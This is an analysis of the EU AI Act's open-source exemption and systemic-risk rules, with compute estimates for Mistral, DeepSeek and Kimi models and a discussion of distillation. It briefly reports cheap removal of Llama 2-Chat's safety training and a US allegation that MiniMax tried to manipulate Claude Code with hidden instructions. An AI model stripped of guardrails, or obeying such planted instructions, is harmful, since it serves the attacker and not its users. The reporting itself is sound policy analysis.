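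The second part covers data sources. The developer must name the large public datasets it used, describe data it licensed or obtained from other parties, and disclose whether it trained on data from its own users or on text generated by other models. It must also describe its web crawlers and list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The third part describes how the developer handled copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

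The summary has to be public by the time the developer places the model on the market, so Mistral's was due on 6 October. It does not have to list individual works, so a newspaper could learn from it that a developer had scraped its site heavily, but not which articles the developer had used. If the newspaper's domain falls outside the top 10%, the summary might not mention it.

### Disputes over the Commission's reading

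Some open-source developers would like unmonetised models to be outside these rules. The preamble to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, states that supplying free and open-source software is not a commercial activity if the manufacturer does not monetise it. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, a guide on Hugging Face, suggests that a similar approach might apply to AI models. A developer that gave away a model and earned nothing from it would then not be a provider, and would not need a copyright policy or a training-content summary.

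The AI Act's structure suggests that unmonetised models can be on the market in the legal sense. Articles 53(2) and 54(6) exempt open models from some duties but not others, and the Commission reads these exemptions as covering only unmonetised models. If such models were never on the market, the exemptions would apply to almost nothing. The argument that they are not on the market is more convincing for hobbyists and academics, who often have no commercial activity anyway.

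Recital 103 can also support a much narrower exemption than the Commission's. It lists technical support and other services related to a model, including those provided through a software platform, as ways of monetising it. Read literally, that would include an optional paid API, so DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral would lose the exemption for open models whose hosting they sell. The Commission avoids this result by allowing optional paid services. Its reading fits the exemption's purpose better, since few companies train large models without selling something related to them, but it is more generous than the recital's wording.

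A lab could challenge the monetisation test on the ground that Article 53(2) does not mention money. The test comes from the preamble, which helps courts interpret the Act but is not binding. That argument would not help Mistral Large 4 or Kimi K3, because their licences do not qualify for the exemption even if the Commission may not consider monetisation.

Moonshot and Mistral have a more practical objection. Their licences leave most users unrestricted and mainly stop cloud companies from selling the labs' work without paying for it. A lab that cannot protect its hosting income might stop publishing its best weights, which would leave European users worse off. But a lab that fails the test can still publish its models. It must provide extra documentation and, if it is outside the EU, appoint a representative. The licence restriction also matters more than it seems to for very large models.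 The standard version of Large 4 needs eight high-end Nvidia processors, according to KIberblick, so most companies that want to use it will depend on a hosting provider.

Other critics think the Commission asks for too little. The Open Source Initiative's October 2024 definition of open-source AI requires the training code and detailed information about the training data, but the Commission requires neither for the exemption. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* page records an Apache 2.0 licence and no information about the data used for pretraining or fine-tuning, yet the licence passes the Commission's test. The Commission can answer that the Act's own definition covers only weights, architecture and usage, and that the training-content summary deals with data separately. But even a complete summary would fall well short of the Open Source Initiative's requirement, because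 nobody could reconstruct the training data from a list of the most-used domains.

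## How does a model with systemic risk lose the exemption?

A general-purpose model with systemic risk gets no exemption, even if its open release meets every condition on licence, payment and publication. The last sentence of Article 53(2) excludes these models, and Article 54(6) does the same for the exemption from appointing an EU representative. A lab therefore has to know whether its model has systemic risk, and the answer can change during training or after release.

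### The capability test and the compute presumption

Under Article 51(1)(a), a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The standard is relative, so a model that would have met it in 2024 might fall short if a lab released it today. The European Commission has not fixed the required level of capability and expects it to change as models improve.

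A lab can't easily apply that test before training a model, so Article 51(2) presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP meets it. Recital 111, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, counts pretraining, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation towards the total. Suppose a lab uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining, 1.5 × 10^24 for generating synthetic data and 10^24 for fine-tuning. The total of 1.05 × 10^25 exceeds the threshold, even though each stage alone is below it.

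The compute count also continues after release, because the Commission treats all further training by the original developer as part of the same model. A lab that released a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP under Apache 2.0 would lose the exemption if it used another 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train an update.

### Notification, often before training ends

The two-week period for notifying the European Commission often starts before training does. Providers have to reserve computing capacity for large training runs in advance, so they usually know early that a model will cross the threshold. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate the total compute before the main pretraining run begins. If a lab settles its compute budget on 1 March and expects to use 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, its notification is due by 15 March, even if it does not plan to release the model until the autumn. A lab whose estimate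 falls below the threshold must keep tracking its compute in case the plan changes.

The notification must give the compute figure to two significant figures and explain how the provider arrived at it, including any approximations.

Recital 112 says early notice is particularly useful for open models, because measures to comply with the Act "may be more difficult to implement" once a developer has published the weights. If the AI Office hears about the model during training, it can raise problems while the developer still controls every copy.

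It is less clear when the duty begins to bind a lab in China that has not decided whether to release its model in Europe. By the Act's definition, a provider places a model on the EU market, so the lab could argue that it has nothing to notify until it plans a European release. A company that routinely uploads its weights for worldwide download would find that argument hard to make.

### Rebutting the presumption

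Along with its notification, a provider may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, but it has to supply the evidence. The European Commission asks for benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished, and strongly advises adding details such as the model's architecture, data, context length and expected use of tools. It will also consider how far the compute exceeds the threshold, so a model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP should have a better case than one at 5 × 10^25.

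The most promising argument is that the model does not match "the most advanced models", however much compute it took to train. An open-weight lab that trails the leaders could support this by comparing its benchmark scores with theirs. But the Commission will ask whether the evidence "manifestly" calls the presumption into question. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms, uses the same word. Under that law, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, failed to rebut a similar presumption and lost in court in 2024, while the Commission accepted Google's arguments about Gmail. The AI Act's text requires only "sufficiently substantiated arguments", so a lab whose arguments were rejected could claim that the Commission had applied too strict a standard.

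A provider cannot use safeguards, whether existing or planned, to rebut a model's classification as having systemic risk. The Commission reasons that a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing. A lab therefore cannot escape the classification by training its model to refuse dangerous requests or by banning weapons development in the licence. Presumably it cannot do so by promising to keep the weights private either. The lab still has safety duties under Article 55, though it can count such measures towards them.

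A rebuttal does not suspend the duties either. They apply from the moment the model meets the test, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision. A lab that wants to publish its weights before the Commission decides must have its documentation ready and, if it is outside the EU, must have appointed a representative.

Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and let it see the file. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the safety duties end when it informs the provider, and a qualifying open release presumably regains its exemption then. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially or if the information it gave turns out to have been wrong.

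### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also classify a model as having systemic risk by its own decision. If a provider fails to give a required notification, the Commission can designate the model and fine the provider. The duties then apply from the date the model met the test for systemic risk, so a lab gains no legal advantage by failing to notify.

A model below 10^25 FLOP loses the exemption only if the Commission finds, using the criteria in Annex XIII, that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria include the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. A model that took relatively little compute to train but can carry out long tasks by itself could therefore lose the exemption.

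Annex XIII also covers reach, and presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This count is a poor measure of an open model's reach, because a company that downloads weights from a public repository does not normally register with the developer, and a company that uses them through a cloud platform registers with the platform. A very popular open model might therefore have few registered users, although the Commission could still designate it on other grounds.

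The Commission can act alone or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The Commission appointed the experts only in June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), and their remit includes classifying models.

When the Commission designates a model under Annex XIII, the duties start as soon as it informs the provider. Article 52 allows no grace period, even for an open-source developer that has never had to write the documentation. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes technical talks with providers as its "first tool of choice", so the AI Office would probably give such a developer some time in practice. Six months after designation, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. If the Commission refuses, the provider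 must wait another six months before asking again.

The Act provides no such reassessment for models that entered the class through the compute threshold. Their providers can present arguments with the notification, but Article 52 does not cover a model that was among the most advanced when its developer notified it and no longer is three years later. An open model might therefore never regain the exemption, even after newer exempt models have become more capable.

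### Which duties return and which are new

In the table, "ordinary open model" means a release that qualifies for the exemption. Providers of open-weight models with restrictive licences, such as Mistral Large 4, have the same duties as providers of closed models.

| Duty | Ordinary open model | Ordinary closed model | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy | Applies | Applies | Still applies |
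| Training-content summary | Applies | Applies | Still applies |
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Exempt | Applies | Returns, with extra content |
| Documentation for companies building on the model | Exempt | Applies | Returns |
| EU representative, for labs outside the EU | Exempt | Applies | Returns |
| Notification to the Commission | None | None | New |
| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | None | None | New |
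| Assessment and reduction of systemic risks | None | None | New |
| Tracking and reporting of serious incidents | None | None | New |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its hardware | None | None | New |

A Chinese lab with a qualifying open model goes from two duties to ten when the model is classified as having systemic risk, whereas with a closed model it would go from five to ten. The technical documentation also becomes longer, because Annex XI requires providers of these models to describe their evaluations, adversarial testing and how they adapted the model, for instance through fine-tuning.

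### Why lawmakers drew the line here

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no chapter on general-purpose models. After the release of ChatGPT, the European Parliament added one to its negotiating position of June 2023. Its version required developers of all "foundation models", the term then in use, to manage risks and to test and document their models, and it expressly included models under free and open-source licences. GitHub, Hugging Face and other supporters of open development asked for lighter requirements for open projects.

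That autumn the Spanish government, which chaired the talks on behalf of the member states, proposed tiers, with the strictest duties for the most powerful models. France, Germany and Italy objected, and argued in a joint paper in November that the Act should regulate uses of AI and not the underlying technology. For foundation models they wanted "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Developers would publish model cards, which are short descriptions of a model's abilities and limits, and would at first face no penalties for breaking the codes.

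France wanted to protect Mistral, founded only that spring, and Germany wanted to protect Aleph Alpha, a developer in Heidelberg. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, was advising Mistral and lobbying against the rules. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, compared a model to a programming language, arguing that governments ban malware without regulating the C language it might be written in. Critics answered that if the law covered only uses of models, small companies building products on them would be responsible for flaws that only the model's developer could find or fix.

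Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. It kept binding duties for all general-purpose models, with extra ones above 10^25 FLOP, and exempted open-source models below that level from the documentation duties. The three governments did not get self-regulation, although the voluntary Code gives developers a say in how they comply. Mistral avoided the extra duties at first because its 2023 models were far below the threshold. President Macron criticised the deal a few days later, warning that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer invented. The member states approved the text unanimously in February 2024.

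Recitals 102 and 103 justify the exemption mainly by the transparency of open releases, and deny it to developers that monetise their models. Under Recital 104, if a model poses systemic risk, its openness is not "a sufficient reason to exclude compliance" with the Act.

People can learn a lot about a model from its published weights, but publishing them does not make the model less dangerous, so openness can't replace testing or risk reduction. This explains the new safety duties better than it explains the three duties that return when a model loses the exemption. The authorities do need technical documentation to check the provider's safety work, since weights don't show how a lab tested its model. But if a configuration file and usage instructions are enough for a company that builds on a small open model, it is hard to see why the same company needs a separate document for a model trained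 with more than 10^25 FLOP.

### Should the exemption end at systemic risk?

The best argument for the line is that publishing weights is irreversible. If a company discovers that its closed model helps people write malware, it can block those requests, suspend accounts or withdraw the model. A developer that has published weights can release a safer version, but it can't delete the copies people have already downloaded. Careful testing before release is therefore at least as important for an open model as for a closed one. Recital 110 of the Act's preamble reflects this concern, listing "the potential to remove guardrails" among the factors that influence systemic risk.

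Removing those guardrails is cheap. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish undid the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat with one graphics processor and less than $200. Afterwards, the model refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two benchmarks. Llama 2 was too weak to pose much danger, but the result suggests that developers who release open weights should judge a model by what it can do once its safety training is removed.

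Supporters of open models reply that openness itself improves safety. Independent researchers can examine the weights, repeat the developer's tests and find flaws that the developer missed or chose not to disclose. A paid API allows this only to a limited extent. Such scrutiny is a good reason to value open releases, but most of it comes after publication, when it is too late to withhold the model. It also complements the developer's own duties but doesn't replace them, because outside researchers aren't obliged to assess a model's risks.

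Critics also object to how suddenly the duties increase. A model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP can be exempt, while one trained with 2% more compute has the full set of duties. A lab might respond by keeping its largest models closed, and Europe would lose the research and competition that the exemption is meant to encourage.

Closing a model would not remove any of these duties, because a closed model with systemic risk has the same ten. At the threshold, the lab loses the exemption that spares open models from preparing two sets of documents and appointing a representative. Both cost little for a company that can afford a training run of this size.

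The objection is stronger if it is about how difficult the duties are rather than how many there are. A lab can reduce the risks of a closed model by monitoring users and filtering requests, but it loses both options when it publishes the weights. Some models might therefore be acceptable only in closed form. Supporters of the Act can reasonably see that as the intended result for a dangerous model. But if people can already download an equally capable model from a lab that ignores the rules, keeping a European one closed does little to make Europeans safer, and its users lose a lot.

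### The ageing threshold

Almost everyone involved accepts that the 10^25 FLOP threshold is out of date, but there are reasons to move it in either direction. Labs now train many models with more compute than the best models of 2023 used, so a threshold meant to identify the most advanced models also covers a growing number of others, which is a reason to raise it. But better training methods also let a lab reach the same ability with less compute, so some dangerous models could fall below the threshold. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary and mentions algorithmic improvements as an example, which taken alone would suggest lowering it.

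Governments have mostly wanted a higher compute threshold. In July 2025 Bertuzzi (2025), a journalist at the regulatory news service MLex, reported that France and Germany were pushing to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states that September. It had already commissioned research on the subject, and in October 2025 its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), announced six reports on classifying models, including one about compute thresholds.

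Progress then slowed. An internal Commission document from February 2026 moved the criteria for designating models down the list of priorities, according to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026). This item is presumably the Commission's power to refine Annex XIII. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises Bertuzzi's report, lists a review of the compute threshold among the priorities and says it was uncertain whether lower-priority items would have to wait until after 2026.

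The Commission can review the threshold without committing to change it. In April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had still not committed to a change, although he expected tens of models to cross the threshold in the following months. The AI Omnibus did not change the threshold in July, and there has been no sign of a new one since.

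The Commission can change it without another law by adopting a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that the Commission writes itself. Under Article 97, as set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months, which either can extend to six. Even an act adopted in December 2026 would normally not apply before March 2027.

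If the threshold rose to 10^26 FLOP, the developer of an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and released under Apache 2.0 could go back from ten duties to two. The Commission would then have to rely on designation to cover dangerous models below the new threshold. It can already designate models under Annex XIII, but the vague criteria there make its decisions harder to predict and easier to challenge. Raising the threshold while postponing work on the criteria would therefore be unwise.

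### The missing list of models

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets, but sets no deadline. As of early December 2026, there is no sign that the Commission has published the list. The Commission names no model in its account of the enforcement powers it gained in August, although it confirms that providers have been sending it information since 2025. Claims that the Commission has "designated" a particular open model therefore have no official source and usually rest on outside estimates of training compute.

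Companies that use open models have practical reasons to want the list. Without it, a European firm building on a large Apache-licensed model can't be sure whether the developer owes it documentation, and a firm that plans to retrain the model extensively can't tell whether it would take on safety duties.

The public also has no way to tell whether a lab has failed to notify. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 three civil society groups wrote to EU leaders, saying that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. The groups asked the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims about compute. Open weights make such a check only a little easier, because they don't reveal the number of training tokens or the compute spent on synthetic data.

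## Which Mistral and Chinese models are above the compute threshold?

There is no official list, so anyone checking an open model against the threshold of 10^25 FLOP has to estimate its training compute from its developer's published figures. By such estimates, Mistral Large 4 is probably above the threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is almost exactly at it, since pretraining alone took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek's smaller Flash models appear to be below it.

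### Two ways to count

The annex to the European Commission's Guidelines describes two methods for estimating training compute and leaves providers free to use another. The architecture-based method calculates compute from the model's design. For each training token, the computer runs a forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, and a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) and the backward pass about four, so training a dense model takes about 6 × P × D operations, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Generating text needs only forward passes, so it takes about 2 × P operations per token.

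The hardware-based method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H their peak speed in operations per second, and U their utilisation, the share of that peak they achieve. In one of the Commission's examples, training a language model took 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. With a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the Commission calculates a total of 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

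All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision. Training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones roughly doubles a chip's peak speed, but it doesn't reduce the number of operations a lab must count.

The Commission accepts an estimate if the provider's best judgement is that it is accurate to within 30%, and expects the provider to document its assumptions. If a lab reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could therefore be as high as 1.04 × 10^25, and if it reports 1.4 × 10^25, the true figure could be just under the threshold of 10^25. Article 51(2) refers to the compute a lab used, not the compute it reported, so a model can be above the threshold even if the lab's estimate was below it. A careful estimate that turned out too low would presumably excuse only the late notification.

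### What goes into the total

As a general rule, the Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

| Activity | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Yes, including discarded samples |
| Training weights that the lab merges into the model or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
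| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Training a teacher model used in distillation | No |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

The compute used to generate discarded samples counts because the lab had to generate them to find the good ones. If a lab generates 100 answers to a problem and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. Public synthetic data is exempt because a lab may be unable to tell it apart from other public text.

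These rules apply when a lab checks whether its model has systemic risk. For ordinary models, the Commission counts only the compute that directly updates the parameters, so generating synthetic data doesn't affect whether a small model reaches 10^23 FLOP.

Under the rule on existing weights, a company that modifies a model just below the systemic-risk threshold can't become a provider without also exceeding that threshold. Suppose the original took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that modifies it becomes a provider only if it adds more than a third of that, or 3.2 × 10^24. The original compute counts towards the new model's total, which would then be at least 1.29 × 10^25.

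### DeepSeek-V3 as a worked example

DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and, according to DeepSeek's technical report, 14.8 trillion tokens of training data. If the formula used all the parameters, the total would be 6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold.

That figure is wrong because V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, not a dense one. Much of its network is divided into many small sub-networks called experts. For each token, a router chooses a few experts, and the rest are not used. Only 37 billion parameters are active for any one token, so the correct calculation is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is a third of the threshold.

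For "some dense large language models", the Commission defines P as the total number of parameters. Its general rule is to multiply the number of passes by the operations in each pass. For a mixture-of-experts model, that means counting only the active parameters.

The hardware figures confirm this. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which have the same 16-bit peak speed as the H100. At that speed throughout, they could have performed about 9.9 × 10^24 operations. The lower estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 implies a utilisation of 33%, which is plausible. The higher estimate of 6 × 10^25 would need six times the chips' 16-bit peak. DeepSeek did much of the training in 8-bit arithmetic, but even at twice the speed the chips could not have come close to that total. At the 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in its examples, the 16-bit calculation gives 5 × 10^24,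 well below the threshold.

### The models of 2026

The estimates in the table come from applying the Commission's two methods to the developers' figures. "Active" means the parameters used for each token.

| Model | Inputs | Estimate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 49 billion active; 4,000 chips for about two months | About 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP at 33% utilisation | Probably above |
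| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion active; 33 trillion tokens | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP before post-training | Probably above, narrowly |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion active; 32 trillion tokens | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP before post-training | Below |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8 or 16 billion active | Would need over 100 trillion tokens to cross | Probably below |
| Kimi K3 | Roughly 3 trillion parameters in total | None | Unknown, plausibly above |
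| Kimi K3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.8 Max, GLM-5.3, MiniMax's latest | – | None | Unknown |

A lab may have published the figures for a model described as "unknown". In most cases, anyone who has the model's active parameter count and training token count can work out whether it is above the threshold. Dividing 10^25 by six times the active parameters gives the number of training tokens at which a model crosses the threshold. That is about 83 trillion tokens for a model with 20 billion active parameters, 42 trillion for one with 40 billion, and 17 trillion for one with 100 billion.

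**Mistral Large 4.** *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Mistral trained the model from scratch over roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. Each chip has a 16-bit peak of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second. Over 60 days, the chips would perform 1.7 × 10^25 operations at DeepSeek-V3's utilisation of 33%, or 2.6 × 10^25 at 50%. Mistral would have stayed below the 10^25 threshold only if utilisation was under about 19%.

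The architecture-based method gives some reason for caution about the estimate of 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. If all of that compute had gone into pretraining, Mistral would have needed about 58 trillion tokens, far more than the 33 trillion DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. Utilisation may have been lower than assumed, or part of the two months may have gone into other kinds of training. But the model would cross the threshold after only 34 trillion tokens. After the preview, Mistral also spent three more weeks on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training reinforces the successful attempts, before releasing the weights. If it used the same chips at only 10% utilisation, that would add 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP to the total.

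Franzen reports that Mistral Large 3 has 41 billion active parameters and was trained on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, but doesn't give the training time or token count. At 33% utilisation, the chips would need about four months to reach 10^25 FLOP, so the model could be above or below the threshold. The threshold matters more for Large 3 than for Large 4, because Large 3 has an Apache 2.0 licence and could still qualify for the open-source exemption. Large 4's licence probably rules out the exemption anyway, so for Large 4 the threshold mainly affects whether Mistral has the extra safety duties.

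**DeepSeek-V4-Pro.** DeepSeek reports 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion pretraining tokens in its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The formula gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP from these figures, 3% below the threshold, but the full total could be above it. The formula leaves out most of the computation that relates each token to the others in a long text, and V4-Pro trained on texts of up to a million tokens. Post-training also counts, and generating about 3 trillion tokens of trial answers during reinforcement learning would be enough to take V4-Pro over the threshold. Generating a large body of private synthetic data for pretraining would be enough too.

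DeepSeek could make an unusual argument for excluding part of the post-training. It first trained specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then used them as teachers for a combined model. The Commission excludes the training of teacher models, so DeepSeek could leave out the specialists' training, but not the final stage in which the combined model learned from them. Even so, an addition of 3% seems more likely than not.

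DeepSeek released V4-Pro as a preview on 24 April 2026 and an official version on 13 August, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI hardware and models. Any training between those dates counts towards the model's total compute. If that total is over the threshold, DeepSeek could use its own report to help contest the classification, because the report puts V4-Pro's reasoning about three to six months behind the most advanced models.

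**DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash**, DeepSeek's newer small model, is probably below the threshold, while V4-Pro, which has similar abilities, is probably just above it. This shows that compute is a poor measure of ability. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists 8 and 16 billion active parameters for the newer model, compared with 49 billion for V4-Pro, and reports that the two base models perform equally well overall on DeepSeek's internal tests. It attributes part of the improvement to better selection of training data. With 16 billion active parameters, V4.1-Flash would need about 104 trillion pretraining tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP.

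In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 describes Kimi K3 as a bit less than twice the size of V4-Pro, which would mean roughly 3 trillion parameters. Training compute depends more on how many parameters are active per token. If we guess that K3 uses the same share as V4-Pro, about 3%, it would cross the threshold after about 18 trillion training tokens, little more than half of what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

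### Older models and estimates from benchmarks

The research group Epoch AI has published a list of 33 models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. The list, which runs only to about mid-2025, includes two models each from Mistral and Z.ai.

| Model | Epoch AI's estimate | Epoch AI's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | Low precision |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | Low precision |
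| GLM-4 | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | High precision |
| GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | Low precision |

Epoch AI based the GLM-4 figure on the model's size and training data. For the first Mistral Large, it divided the known cost of training by what a French cloud company charges for chips. The Mistral estimate is only 10% above the threshold, well within the 30% margin of error that the Commission allows even developers with full records.

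Where a developer has published too little, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and they were too high for all three Chinese models. Epoch AI's direct calculation for Qwen2.5-72B is 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the 10^25 threshold, but the benchmark-based estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it. For DeepSeek-V2, the benchmark-based estimate was 4.6 times too high. Three models are a small sample, but the method will overestimate compute for labs that train efficiently. High scores alone are therefore weak evidence that Qwen 3.8 Max or GLM-5.3 exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

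### How distillation keeps the count low

In distillation, a lab trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a more capable one, the teacher. The student can gain much of the teacher's skill with a small fraction of the compute used to train the teacher.

Suppose a lab uses a teacher model with 49 billion active parameters, trained with 10^25 FLOP, to generate 5 trillion tokens, and keeps the best tenth. Generating all 5 trillion takes 2 × 49 billion × 5 trillion, or 4.9 × 10^23 FLOP, all of which counts toward the student's total. Training a student with 13 billion active parameters on the 500 billion tokens kept adds only 3.9 × 10^22. If the student's own pretraining took as much compute as V4-Flash's, its total would be about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the threshold. That total excludes the 10^25 FLOP used to train the teacher.

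If the lab had started from the teacher's weights instead, all of the teacher's compute would have counted. The Commission therefore treats these two ways of reusing a high-compute model differently, although either can produce a very capable new one. Counting the teacher's compute for distilled models would also cause problems, since even a tiny student of a large model would exceed the threshold. But under the current rule, the Commission can't rely on compute to identify capable distilled models. It would have to apply the capability test directly or designate them.

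There is also some tension within the Guidelines when a lab distils its own model. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell one model from another, and it treats anything a developer does after the main pretraining run as part of the same model. On that view, a student could belong to the same legal model as its teacher and share its classification, even though the teacher's compute does not count. The case for treating a student as a separate model is stronger if it had its own large pretraining run.

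### The US allegations

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, summarises the allegations:

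- DeepSeek ran organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models from late 2024.
- Moonshot took millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT for its Kimi models from mid-2025.
- Alibaba distilled Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve Qwen.
- MiniMax extracted reasoning and reinforcement learning data, and tried to manipulate Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code with hidden instructions.
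- StepFun took reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026.
- Z.ai extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026.

These accusations come from one government and target companies from a rival country, and they do not establish how much distillation contributed to each model. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) includes analysts who think distillation is not the only explanation for the Chinese labs' progress. V4.1-Flash gives their view some support, since DeepSeek describes specific changes to its data and design that would save compute.

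The agencies also argued that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the data it acquired through distillation. The estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3 has the same limitation, because it covers only DeepSeek's own training and excludes any compute another company may have used to generate that data.

### Do outputs from another lab's model count?

The Commission's rule on synthetic data covers "the forward passes used to generate the data" if the data is not public. It does not specify who has to run them. Answers that a lab obtains through another company's API are not normally public, so on a literal reading the lab must count the compute the other company used to generate them. This applies whether the lab paid for the answers or got them through fraudulent accounts.

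The literal reading, which counts the compute a competitor's model uses to generate training data, seems the better one, though the Commission has not addressed outputs from other companies' models. Recital 111 expressly includes synthetic data generation, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that Article 51(2) covers only compute used to train the lab's own model and that a competitor answering questions is not training anything. A lab could also object that it can't measure this compute, since companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish how many parameters their models use per token. That objection is weak because the Commission lets providers approximate when precise information isn't available.

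Counting the compute used to generate purchased or stolen outputs would rarely change whether a model is above the threshold. Suppose a lab collected 10 billion tokens from a model with a trillion active parameters, twenty times as many as V4-Pro. Generating them would take 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.2% of the threshold. Ten million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each would take 2%. Such outputs could push a model over the threshold only if it was already very close, as V4-Pro is. Most of their value comes from the teacher model's training, and that compute doesn't count toward the student model's total, no matter who owns the teacher.

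### Which models have until August 2027?

The 2027 deadline for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 may also cover later versions built on the same base. The Commission applies the deadline to these models "throughout their entire lifecycle". A model's lifecycle starts with the large pretraining run and includes the developer's later training.

DeepSeek released V3.2 in late 2025, after the cut-off date. But according to *DeepSeek V4*, a technical comparison on a personal website, V3.2 continued V3's pretraining with about 946 billion more tokens, while V4 was trained from scratch. On the Commission's reading, V3.2 is legally the same model as V3 and has until August 2027 to comply. So does R1, which DeepSeek also built on V3's base. V4 is a new model and had to comply from its release in April 2026.

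By the same reasoning, Mistral has until August 2027 to comply for Large 2, which it released in 2024, but not for Large 4, which it trained from scratch. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, weeks before the cut-off. Later K2 versions would keep the 2027 deadline if Moonshot built them on the same base, but not if it pretrained a new model. Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025, so the same test applies to its later versions.

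The Court of Justice might not accept this reading. Article 111(3) gives extra time to models already on the market, and nobody could download V3.2 in the EU before August 2025. The extra time makes sense for training that a lab finished before the rules applied, but is harder to justify for data it collected afterwards. The Commission is also stricter with other companies. One that added more than a third of V3's compute would normally have become the provider of a new model, whereas DeepSeek could add any amount and the result would still count as the old model.

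A lab might also follow its first pretraining run with a second of similar size. The Commission describes the large pretraining run as the one that builds the model's general capabilities, and either run could fit that description. If the second run starts a new lifecycle, the lab loses the later deadline. If it only counts as further development of the first model, a lab could keep developing a 2025 base model almost indefinitely without ever being treated as having released a new one.

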